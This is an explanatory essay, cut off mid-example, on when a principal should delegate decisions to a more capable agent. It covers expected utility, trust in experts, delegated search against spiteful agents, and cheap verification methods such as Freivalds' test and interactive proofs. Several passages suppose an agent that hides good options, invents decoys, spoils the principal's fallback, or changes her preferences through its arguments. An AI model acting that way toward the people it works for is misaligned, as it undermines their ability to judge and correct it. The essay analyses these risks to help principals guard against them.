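# Delegating decisions to a more capable agent: expected utility, trust and private information

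## Choosing to delegate by one's own beliefs

Delegation occurs when one party, the principal, hands a decision to another, the agent. Patients delegate to doctors, savers to investment advisers, and company owners to managers. Often the agent is more capable than the principal because it knows more, reasons better, or can consider more possibilities. Economists study delegation as a principal–agent problem, and philosophers encounter it when they ask whose judgement a person ought to defer to. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes an extreme case in which an agent builds its own, far more intelligent successor. In one sense the builder has all the power, because it decides exactly what to build, but in another sense the successor does, because of its greater intelligence.

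A principal has to use her existing judgement to decide whether to delegate, since she cannot use the agent's beliefs to settle whether she should rely on them. Decision theory's standard account of how to choose under uncertainty applies to delegation with little change.

### The rule and its source

The account needs four terms. A state is a way the world might be, outside the chooser's control and often unknown to her. An option is something she can choose, with a result that depends on the state. Utility is a number for how strongly she prefers a result, and probability, in the version that matters here, is her own degree of belief that a given state is the actual one. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by those probabilities:

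EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a(s))

She should choose the option for which this number is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility rule with an umbrella. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she will be dry but encumbered in any weather, which she values at 5. If she leaves it, she gets 0 in the rain and 10 in the sun, an average of 4, so she takes it. If she instead valued being dry and unencumbered at 8, dry but encumbered at 4, and wet at 2, she would rank the three results in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 on average and taking it only 4, so she should leave it. Anyone choosing for her therefore needs to know how much worse it is for her to be wet than encumbered, as well as how she ranks the results.

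The statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, he treated an act as a function from states to outcomes and started only from a person's preferences among acts. One of his axioms requires that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences never run in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that when she chooses between two acts, she ignores any state in which they have the same outcome. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all his axioms, she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique once its zero and unit are fixed. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had proposed a similar result from different axioms in 1926,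 without a full proof.

Nothing in those axioms requires her probabilities to match the facts. A person with wildly mistaken beliefs can satisfy every one of them.

### Delegation as one more option

Savage's definition of an act is generous. Any assignment of outcomes to states counts, and "let the agent choose" is such an assignment. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, build their model of delegation on this observation. They write S for the agent's choice. The agent's beliefs vary with the state of the world, so S may be one option in one state and a different option in another. The principal does not know which state she is in, so she does not know what S will turn out to be, but she can still work out its expected utility. If handing over the decision costs her *c*, in units of utility, she should delegate when

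E[u(S)] − c > max E[u(a)]

where *a* ranges over the options she could pick herself and both expectations use her probabilities.

The worked example has two states, which the principal considers equally likely. One option yields 1 in state *a* and −1 in state *b*, and the other yields the reverse, so each is worth 0 to her. She thinks the agent would put probability 0.8 on *a* if *a* were the true state, and 0.9 on *b* if *b* were. It would then pick the correct option in both states, so S yields 1 for certain. Delegation is valuable to her only because it gives her this pattern of payoffs, which neither original option offers. The agent is never certain of the state, but it picks correctly as long as it gives the true state a probability above 0.5.

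Most agents sometimes lean the wrong way. Suppose a traveller must take either the coast road or the hill road. One of them gets her there (utility 1) and the other does not (utility 0). She is at 50–50. A local guide offers to choose, and she thinks he picks the correct road 80 per cent of the time, whichever road that is. Her beliefs about the road and about the guide together make four states:

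| Correct road | Guide picks | Her probability | Utility if she delegates | Utility if she takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | Coast | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Coast | Hill | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hill | Coast | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hill | Hill | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

Delegating to the guide is worth 0.8 to her, and her own best choice is worth 0.5. If he charges a fee worth 0.1 to her, delegating is still better, at 0.7 against 0.5, and she should pay anything up to 0.3. Her own confidence matters as much as his skill. If she were 75 per cent sure of the coast road, the guide would still be the better judge of roads, but his advantage would be only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 fee, so she should decide for herself.

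She need not know the guide's accuracy for certain. If she thinks it equally likely that he is right 60 per cent of the time and that he is always right, the average is again 80 per cent, and only the average matters for a single trip. She also need not be willing to hand him other decisions. To prefer his judgement on every possible question, she would need what Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call total trust, a far stronger condition than thinking he has a good sense of direction.

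### A rational choice that turns out worse

Now suppose the guide's true rate was 40 per cent. Delegation was then worth 0.4 less the fee, or 0.3, and she would have done better to toss a coin. Her choice was still rational because, given what she believed when she made it, no option open to her looked better. Choosing by one's own beliefs guarantees only this. Someone with better figures could rightly tell her that hiring the guide was a mistake, but not that it was irrational, unless she had evidence about the guide and ignored it.

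Delegating can also turn out badly through bad luck, even when her beliefs about the guide are accurate. A guide who is right 80 per cent of the time still sends her down the wrong road on one trip in five, so one bad result is weak evidence that she misjudged him.

A run of bad results is much stronger evidence. Suppose she starts with odds of nine to one that his rate is 80 per cent rather than 40. Her average estimate is then 76 per cent, which still justifies the fee. If he is wrong on four of the first five trips, Bayes' rule lowers those odds to about two to nine, her estimate of his accuracy falls to about 47 per cent, and she takes the decision back. She can correct her estimate this way only if she faces the choice repeatedly, finds out each time which road was correct, and gave the lower rate some probability to begin with. If she had been certain of the 80 per cent, no record of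 failures would have changed her estimate.

The case for delegating to a more capable agent rests entirely on her estimate of the agent, and a poor judge of roads may also be a poor judge of guides. Expected utility theory takes her estimate as given, so it offers no separate protection against that error.

### Predicting the result without predicting the choice

In the table, the traveller gives probability 0.5 to the guide's picking the coast road and 0.5 to his picking the hill road. If he decided by tossing a coin, these probabilities would be the same, but her probability of arriving would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Delegation is worthwhile because she thinks his pick is likely to match the correct road, and she can believe this without knowing anything about which road he will pick.

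*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes the point with chess. Yudkowsky cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or those of a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G. He is too weak a player to tell them apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because he predicts that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict each turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. For this, he needs to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city.

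That confidence depends on all of those beliefs. If an equally skilled driver wanted him to miss the flight, missing it would be just as predictable. Chess is also a favourable case, because everyone agrees on what winning is, a beginner can recognise a checkmate, and Kasparov's record is public. A principal who cannot tell a good result from a bad one, or who is unsure what the agent wants, has much less to base such a forecast on.

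The decision to delegate can also rest on knowledge of how the agent works, rather than on a record of past results. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, chose to run it without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

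Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

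*Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, names the resulting state of mind, in which a person grows less sure of the moves and more sure of the outcome. The entry contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast for each move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move is good for a reason you missed, whereas you assume that such a move by RandomBlue is a blunder.

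The principle has exceptions. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, the best play is common knowledge, so a more capable agent has no advantage. A reader's comment beneath the Arbital page raises a harder objection, that a person with enough paper and patience could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move. This is true, so the principle applies only to someone who has less time or computing power than the agent uses. A principal with enough of both to retrace the agent's reasoning could make the decision herself and would have little reason to delegate it.

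### Authority, approval and advice

So far the guide has chosen the road. This is full authority, where the agent decides and the principal chooses only whether to let it. Under approval, the agent proposes an option and she accepts or rejects it. Under advice, the agent tells her what it thinks and she can choose any option, including one it never mentioned.

If the traveller believes the guide is right 80 per cent of the time, full authority, approval and advice all give her the same expected result, because she would approve whatever he proposed and follow whatever he advised. If she believes he is right only 40 per cent of the time, she expects 0.4 from giving him full authority but 0.6 from having him only advise her, since she can then take the other road. Approval also gives her 0.6 when there are two roads, because rejecting one means taking the other. With three roads it might not,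 and the terms would have to specify whether, after a rejection, she chooses freely between the remaining roads, the guide makes another proposal, or there is no journey.

A principal who keeps the last word can always choose to follow the agent blindly. So if consultation is free and the agent behaves the same way in either case, she cannot expect to do worse, by her own beliefs, by taking advice than by giving the agent full authority. An example in *Local Trust* suggests what she loses by delegating fully. Alice is a somewhat overconfident forecaster, and when you learn that she is 75 per cent sure of rain, you become only 70 per cent sure. You will face some bet on rain, and before hearing her forecast you must decide whether to let her handle the bet. You are still better off leaving it to her than deciding on your own. But if you could hear her forecast first, you could correct it and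 turn down the few bets that are worth taking at 75 per cent but not at 70.

Consultation usually has drawbacks, though. If the airport passenger insisted on approving every turn, he would slow the car down, and since he does not know the city, he would have no grounds for rejecting any. The agent may also know more relevant detail than it could ever explain, or lack the time to explain it. And it may behave differently when it knows that the principal has the last word, particularly if it has private information and aims of its own.

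### What the rule assumes

The comparison between S and the principal's own best option assumes that her utility function is fixed. What she wants does not depend on who makes the decision, and dealing with the agent does not change it. If she values making the choice herself, the comparison must include that value, most simply as part of the cost *c*. The comparison also assumes that her beliefs are coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability and that she revises them consistently as she learns.

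Real principals depart from both assumptions. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function fits both preferences. The economist Maurice Allais published examples of this kind in 1953. A principal with such preferences might refuse to delegate to an agent who would risk a certain gain for a slightly larger one, but let the same agent make that trade when neither option was certain.

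Other departures concern belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility, and these arise easily in delegation. If the traveller can say only that the guide is right between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, delegating is worth between 0.4 and 0.8 after the fee. Her own choice is worth 0.5, which falls inside that range, so she cannot use the rule to decide until she settles on a single figure.

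Chess raises a deeper problem. The rules and the position are fully visible, and under the usual laws of probability a perfectly coherent reasoner is certain of every logical truth. Such a reasoner would already know the best move and would not need a master. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue, in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that the framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the fact that one must reason about a smarter agent in abstract terms. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.) The route example avoids this difficulty because the traveller is ignorant of a fact about the world. A principal who is ignorant only of what follows from facts she already has can still estimate how often the agent gets such things right, but in doing so she departs from the theory's ideal of coherence.

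How much this matters is disputed. Herrmann and colleagues concede that their assumption of ideal reasoners on both sides rarely holds in practice, but defend it as a benchmark for rational delegation. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) objects to this kind of defence in general. He argues that Savage's case for the rule depends heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so calling the theory normative does not justify dismissing the evidence. His objection weakens the claim that every rational person must have preferences of Savage's kind. It is less of a problem for the traveller's calculation, which did not require her to rank all conceivable acts. She needed to estimate how often the guide is right and how often she would be right without him, and to have some idea of what the fee was worth to her.

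## Handing over the search and keeping the evaluation

The traveller who hired a guide had to estimate how often the guide was right. A principal who can judge options herself seems to need no such estimate, because she can ask the agent only to search. For example, a family looking for a house can send an estate agent to find candidates, view whatever he finds, and buy only if they prefer it to the best house they found themselves. As long as they can tell a good house from a bad one, it is hard to see how using the agent could hurt them, even if he cares only about his commission.

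### The argument in five premises

The reasoning needs five premises:

1. The principal wants the option with the highest expected utility by her own beliefs.
2. She can evaluate an option more cheaply than she can find it.
3. Her evaluation stays reliable however hard the agent searches.
4. The fact that the agent proposed an option tells her nothing about its value beyond what she can see for herself.
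5. The agent affects the world only through its proposal.

Let *b* be the expected utility of the best option she has found herself, and *p* the expected utility she assigns to the agent's proposal. She accepts the proposal if *p* is greater than *b* and otherwise keeps her own option, so she ends up with the larger of the two, which is never less than *b*. This holds whatever the agent's aims are. If the agent wanted to harm her, the worst it could do is propose something useless, which she would turn down.

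Premise 1 sets her own beliefs as the standard for judging a loss. She cannot do worse by that standard, though like the traveller she may do worse in fact. Premise 2 makes the arrangement worth the effort of evaluating all the proposals, including the useless ones. Premises 3 and 4 ensure that *p* is still the right estimate when the option was picked by a determined agent who may be better informed, and premise 5 ensures that hiring the agent does not lower *b*.

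### Ten options between 0 and 1

Suppose each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the principal can see the value of any option she is shown. The best of *n* options is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. She gets an average of 0.667 if she has time to examine two options herself, and 0.909 if a helpful agent examines ten and gives her the best.

Now suppose the agent is spiteful. It would rather have a proposal accepted than rejected, but among the options she would accept, it offers the worst. If she accepted anything at all, she would get the worst of ten, which is worth 0.091 on average. So before the search she announces a bar *t*, rejects everything below it, and gets 0 if nothing passes. At least one of the ten options passes with probability 1 − t¹⁰, and whatever she accepts is worth at least *t*, so her average is at least

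t(1 − t¹⁰)

A higher bar improves the proposals she accepts but makes it more likely that she gets nothing. The product of the bar, t, and the chance that some option meets it is largest where 11t¹⁰ = 1, at a bar of about 0.787. She then has an acceptable option 91 per cent of the time, so her average is at least 0.909 × 0.787 = 0.715. Her actual average is 0.780, because even the worst acceptable option is usually somewhat above the bar.

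This beats searching for herself, but it is not quite what the argument promised. One time in eleven nothing passes and she is left with 0, because she examined no options of her own. She can combine the two approaches by examining two options first and keeping the better one in reserve:

| Arrangement | Average with a helpful agent | Average with a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| She examines two options and hires nobody | 0.667 | 0.667 |
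| She examines none and accepts anything above 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| She examines two and accepts anything better | 0.923 | 0.731 |
| She examines two and accepts anything that is both better and above 0.787 | 0.912 | 0.866 |

If she keeps her own best option in reserve, she never ends up with anything worse, even if the agent refuses to propose anything. But accepting any proposal that beats this option is a poor rule against a spiteful agent, which can propose something only slightly better. Adding the bar lowers her average utility by 0.011 if the agent is helpful and raises it by 0.135 if the agent is spiteful. She should therefore commit to refusing some proposals that she would prefer to her own best option, unless she is very sure that the agent is helpful.

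### Refusing some good proposals

Economists reached the same conclusion about a much wider class of cases. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who announces which projects she will permit and lets the agent choose among them. She can verify the characteristics of the project the agent chooses, but she does not know which other projects were available.

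Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in a working version with the same title, explain that merger policy prompted the work. Suppose a competition authority wants the largest total gain to firms and consumers together. A firm has two possible mergers. One would raise its profit by 6 and cost consumers 1, and the other would raise its profit by 3 and gain consumers 4. If the authority permits every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the more profitable one, for a total of 5. If the authority permits only mergers that do not harm consumers, the firm has to propose the other, for a total of 7. The authority here achieves a larger total gain by judging mergers on consumer harm instead of total gain. But when the harmful merger is the only one available, the stricter rule blocks it and the authority forgoes a gain of 5.

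Armstrong and Vickers proved that whenever the agent sometimes has more than one project, the principal should forbid some projects that she would strictly prefer to nothing. Suppose she starts by permitting every project she likes, then slightly raises the minimum value a project must have for her. She loses almost nothing directly, because she was almost indifferent to the projects this excludes. But the agent sometimes has to choose another permitted project instead, which is usually worth a good deal more to her than the excluded one. The gain is larger when the excluded project is one the agent likes a lot, because the agent would have chosen it over more of the alternatives.

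One of their examples shows the size of the adjustment for an authority that reviews mergers and cares only about consumers. A merger's profit *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its effect on consumers anything from −1 to 1, independently of profit. The number of possible mergers follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The authority should then require a consumer gain of at least μ*u*/(4 + μ*u*). For the most profitable mergers, the required gain is 0.33 when there are two possible mergers on average and 0.71 when there are ten. As the agent has more projects to choose from, the required gain rises until only the projects that are best for the principal are allowed.

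The model assumes premise 4. Once the agent proposes a project, the principal knows as much about it as the agent does, and the agent's only advantage is knowing which other projects were available.

### How much of the ideal she keeps

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a principal loses by letting the agent pick the proposal. In their main model, the agent draws *n* options independently from a distribution that the principal knows. Each option has a value for her and a possibly unrelated value for the agent, and neither is negative. The agent proposes one option. She sees what it is worth to her, but not the other *n* − 1 options, and accepts or rejects it by a rule she fixed in advance. If she rejects it, both get 0. The benchmark is what she would get on average if she examined all *n* options and took her favourite.

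The principal can provably secure at least half of this benchmark by accepting only options that meet a simple minimum value for her, however far the agent's preferences are from hers.

The proof relies on a result about gambling. A gambler who knows the odds is shown *n* random prizes one at a time and can keep only one. He must take each prize or give it up for good before he sees the next. A prophet, who can foresee all the prizes, takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees the gambler a fixed fraction of the prophet's average winnings, and Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that he can get at least half by taking the first prize above a suitable threshold. In delegation, the prizes correspond to the agent's options, ordered from the one it likes most to the one it likes least. The agent proposes the first option that passes the principal's threshold, which is where the gambler would stop.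 The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so whatever the agent prefers, the principal gets on average at least half of what she would get by always choosing the best option herself.

The proof that the principal gets at least half the benchmark is short. Set the bar θ so that the best of the *n* options passes it with probability one half. For each option, take the average amount by which it exceeds θ (counting 0 when it falls short), and let E be the sum of these averages. The benchmark is at most θ + E. Half the time at least one option passes, and the principal then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her average. When exactly one option passes, the agent has nothing else to propose, so she also gets that option's excess over θ. For any given option, the chance that no other option passes is at least one half, whatever the given option's value, so these excesses contribute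 at least E/2. Her average is therefore at least (θ + E)/2, which is at least half the benchmark.

No rule can guarantee more in general. Suppose nearly all options are worth about 1 to the principal, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent also finds one worth 100 to her, but the agent prefers the ordinary ones. If she accepts ordinary options, the agent always proposes one, and she gets about 1. If she rejects them, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which is also 1 on average. The benchmark is about 2. She would like to accept an ordinary option only when the agent has found nothing better for her, but she cannot see what else it found.

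When the two parties' values are statistically independent and continuously distributed, Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. If the principal can also see what a proposal is worth to the agent, she can set a higher bar for proposals the agent likes more, and the guarantee approaches 74.5 per cent as the number of draws, *n*, grows. Their formula for this guarantee, (1 − 6/n) × 0.745, exceeds 63 per cent only when *n* is at least 40.

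The benchmark in these figures is what the principal could achieve with the agent's search effort, which may be far beyond her own, so half the benchmark may be less than she would get by searching herself. In the example with values between 0 and 1, half the benchmark is 0.455, while examining two options herself gives her 0.667 on average. The bar of 0.787 did better only because it was chosen for that distribution. The general guarantee is more useful when good options are rare. If each option has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, examining two gives her about 2 on average. The best of a hundred is worth about 63 on average, and half of that is still far more than she could expect to find alone.

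### Sets of options, several agents and unknown odds

Often the principal needs several options at once, such as the members of a team. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves that she can still secure half the benchmark when the permitted sets form a matroid. Matroids include rules such as "at most five people" and "at most one from each department", but not budgets. For budgets, and for any other constraint under which every part of a permitted set is also permitted, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of slightly more than 41 per cent, up from 11 per cent. It also presents a family of cases in which no rule can secure as much as 48.2 per cent, so budgets are provably harder than matroids.

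Both results require that the agent gain something from every item she accepts. The matroid paper shows why with a single option worth 1 to the principal and 0 to the agent. The agent loses nothing by proposing nothing, so no rule can guarantee the principal anything. A principal who relies on a bar without an option in reserve can therefore tolerate a spiteful agent only if the agent wants some deal.

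Competition between agents helps the principal. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a guide to the literature, describes models in which several agents make proposals and only the agent whose proposal the principal picks gains anything. An agent that offers a barely acceptable option then risks losing to a rival. According to the guide, Bechtel and Dughmi's *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* showed that when the agents draw on similar sets of options, the principal's share of the benchmark approaches 100 per cent as the number of agents grows.

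Other assumptions are harder to relax. A principal who deals with one agent and knows nothing about the distribution of values cannot guarantee herself any fixed share of the benchmark, because she cannot tell a high bar from a low one. If she delegates repeatedly, she can estimate the distribution from past proposals, but an agent that thinks ahead then has a reason to hold back good options early so that she sets a lower bar later.

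She also has to see what each proposal is worth to her. In *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024), she cannot verify this and can only decide beforehand which options to allow, and no such rule guarantees her a fixed share of the benchmark. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no rule guarantees a fixed share in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) either, where she can verify a proposal's value only at a cost.

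### Getting the agent to search

So far the agent has examined a fixed number of options. In practice it decides how hard to look, and the principal's rule influences that decision. Armstrong and Vickers also analyse an agent that searches at its own expense and stops when it finds a permitted project it likes well enough. If the principal sets a stricter rule, the agent expects to gain less from searching, so it accepts projects it likes less and may search less. To keep it looking, she may have to permit some projects that are bad for her, which reverses the earlier advice to forbid some that are good.

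This is consistent with the claim that she cannot lose, since she can always refuse bad projects and keep her own option. But it limits what she can gain, and she may not be able to tell how much she is missing. In Ulbricht (2016), *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, the principal can pay the agent a bonus for what it finds, but she cannot watch it search and does not know how promising the search is. The agent then almost always stops too early. If she could watch the search or knew how promising it was, she could design the payments so that the agent searched efficiently.

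### When the agent does more than propose

Premise 5 holds exactly when an option that the principal rejects leaves everything as it was, but a search often has effects that she bears whether or not she accepts a proposal. Prospectors drill test holes, drug developers give untried compounds to volunteers, and a headhunter who calls a company's competitors reveals that it is hiring. In the example with values between 0 and 1, suppose the principal keeps the better of two options and accepts anything that beats it. A spiteful agent then adds only 0.064 to her average, so if its search does damage worth 0.1 to her, she would have been better off without the agent.

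The principal can allow for side effects if she can predict them. In a second model, Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider a known list of options, each with a known chance of being feasible and a known cost of testing whether it is. They subtract the total cost of the search from both the principal's utility and the agent's. For each option, the principal should divide the cost of testing by the chance of feasibility, subtract the result from the option's value, and permit the option only if this adjusted value exceeds a threshold. An option worth 10 that costs 1 to test and has a one in four chance of being feasible has an adjusted value of 6. This rule again gives her at least half of what an ideal search of her own would yield after costs. It works because she excludes options that cost too much to test before the search begins. The agent must also share the cost, since an agent that bore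 none of it would have no reason to stop testing once it had found a feasible option to propose.

An agent can defeat the argument more directly by lowering *b*. The estate agent could sell the family's favourite house to another client, or tell its owner that the price is too low. His next proposal then only has to beat the family's remaining options. They would be right to accept it, but they would be worse off than if they had never hired him. Comparing a proposal with the principal's own best option protects her only if the agent hasn't made that option worse.

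Repeated proposals cause a different problem. Suppose the principal holds an option worth 0.6 and has announced that she will accept nothing below 0.787. If the agent reports that it has nothing that good but does have something worth 0.7, she would gain by accepting it. But if the agent expects her to give in, it will hide any better options and wait, and her average against a spiteful agent falls from 0.866 to the 0.731 she would get with no minimum. She still does better than the 0.667 she would get alone, so the original argument still holds, but she loses most of what delegation could have gained her. For the same reason, Armstrong and Vickers point out that their rule requires a principal who can commit herself. If she can, she doesn't need further rounds, because Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that any scheme of messages between the two parties, however elaborate, has the same results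 as some scheme in which the agent makes one proposal and she accepts or rejects it.

She might instead demand to see at least two options and pick the better one herself. If she knew the agent had exactly two, this would give her the best possible outcome. But she usually does not know how many it has, and the agent can invent a decoy. Armstrong and Vickers note that a firm with one merger in mind could easily construct a second that was slightly worse for everyone.

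Premise 5 also has a gap in its wording, because it allows the agent to affect the world through its proposal, and a proposal can affect the principal before she accepts anything. In the formal models, a proposal only identifies an option, and the principal's utility function stays fixed while she considers it. A real proposal comes with photographs, arguments and a deadline. An afternoon with the estate agent may convince the family that they need a large garden. His house is then better than their own by their current preferences, but not by the ones they had when they hired him. To rule this out, the premise would have to specify that a proposal changes nothing unless the principal accepts it.

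That version is too strict, because it would also forbid the agent from saying anything useful. If he points out that the house the family was about to buy has damp, *b* falls, and they should be grateful. They want evidence to change their estimates, but they don't want him to change their preferences. They may find it hard to tell which of the two has changed.

A principal can partly protect herself by writing down her criteria before she sees any proposals, or by having someone who has never met the agent evaluate them. She can also refuse to hear arguments and accept only a bare description of the option. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, refusing to hear arguments does her no harm, because she can see what any option is worth to her as soon as the agent names it. Outside the model, an option may be too complicated for her to evaluate without the agent's explanation, and the more explaining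 it needs, the more chances the agent has to influence her.

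## When evaluating is easier than searching, and when it is not

The family could judge a house in an afternoon, although finding one might have taken them months. Premise 2 is that, in a delegated search, evaluating an option generally takes the principal less effort than finding it. Computer scientists have proved that an easy check works for some problems, even against an agent that is trying to cheat. For many everyday problems no such check exists, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

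### Certificates and the class NP

Suppose a customer has 40 unpaid invoices and sends one payment without saying which of them it covers. The bookkeeper looks for a set of invoices that adds up to exactly that amount. Each invoice is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion. If someone hands her a set, she can check it with at most 40 additions. Computer scientists call her task the subset sum problem, and they call a set that matches the payment a certificate, meaning evidence that lets her quickly confirm that a matching set exists.

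The gap grows quickly with the number of invoices. A computer that tries a billion sets a second needs 18 minutes for 40 invoices and about 38 million years for 80, while the check grows only from 40 additions to 80.

A searcher can avoid trying every set, though. She can split the 40 invoices into two groups of 20, list the roughly one million totals each group can produce, sort both lists, and look for two totals, one from each list, that add up to the payment. That takes tens of millions of steps instead of a trillion, so a huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that a search is hard.

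P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that some yes-or-no questions cannot be answered fast even though their yes answers can be checked fast. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that a fast method can check. Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can answer the question herself needs no certificate. Subset sum is one of the hardest questions in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every subset sum problem, and the checker's advantage is permanent. Without assuming the conjecture, we can't rule out that she has this advantage only because nobody has found a fast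 method yet.

Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows. It doesn't imply that a typical bookkeeper's problem is hard.

A stronger conjecture is now in doubt. The exponential time hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve the worst cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by one of its AI models. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The result was still unconfirmed in early November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm is still not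 fast in the sense above, so P ≠ NP remains open. If the disproof holds up, searching is easier than most computer scientists believed, but the result does not show that it is as easy as checking.

### Checking a matrix product

Sometimes the principal can check an answer cheaply without any certificate. Suppose she asks the agent to multiply two matrices, A and B, each a square table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when *n* is 1,000. The agent returns a table C and claims that it is the product. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this claim:

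1. Toss a coin *n* times and write the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Accept C if the two final lists are the same, and reject it if they differ.

Multiplying an n-by-n table by a list takes n² multiplications. The test does this three times, so for n = 1,000 it needs three million multiplications, while the full product needs a billion.

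For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible results of the coin tosses:

| Coin tosses *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
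| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches this error at least half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry in some column *j*. If every other coin toss is held fixed, changing the toss for column *j* from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two final lists, in the row with the error, by exactly the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two tosses reveals the error. If the principal repeats the test 20 times with new tosses, the chance that a wrong table passes all 20 is less than one in a million, and she has done only 60 million multiplications.

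This guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or ability, but the agent must hand over C before the principal tosses the coins. If the agent knew the tosses would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column undetected.

### Questioning a more powerful prover

A principal can also check claims by asking questions. Suppose an expert tells her that two wines are different, but she can't taste any difference. She pours one of them at random where the expert can't see, asks the expert which it is, and repeats this 20 times. If the wines were the same, the expert could only guess, and would get all 20 answers right less than one time in a million. If the expert does get them all right, the principal can be confident that the wines differ, although she still can't taste the difference.

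Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the general idea in the 1980s as the interactive proof. A verifier with limited computing power asks random questions of a prover who may have far more. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false one except with a small probability.

The bookkeeper could use this if the agent told her that no set of invoices matches the payment. Nobody knows a short certificate for such a claim in general. But if we count 1 for each of the 2⁴⁰ sets that matches and 0 for each that doesn't, the claim is that the total is zero. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, lets her verify a sum like this without adding it up.

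It works the same way on a sum of four terms. The formula g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, has the values 1, 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 8. Suppose the agent claims the sum is 9.

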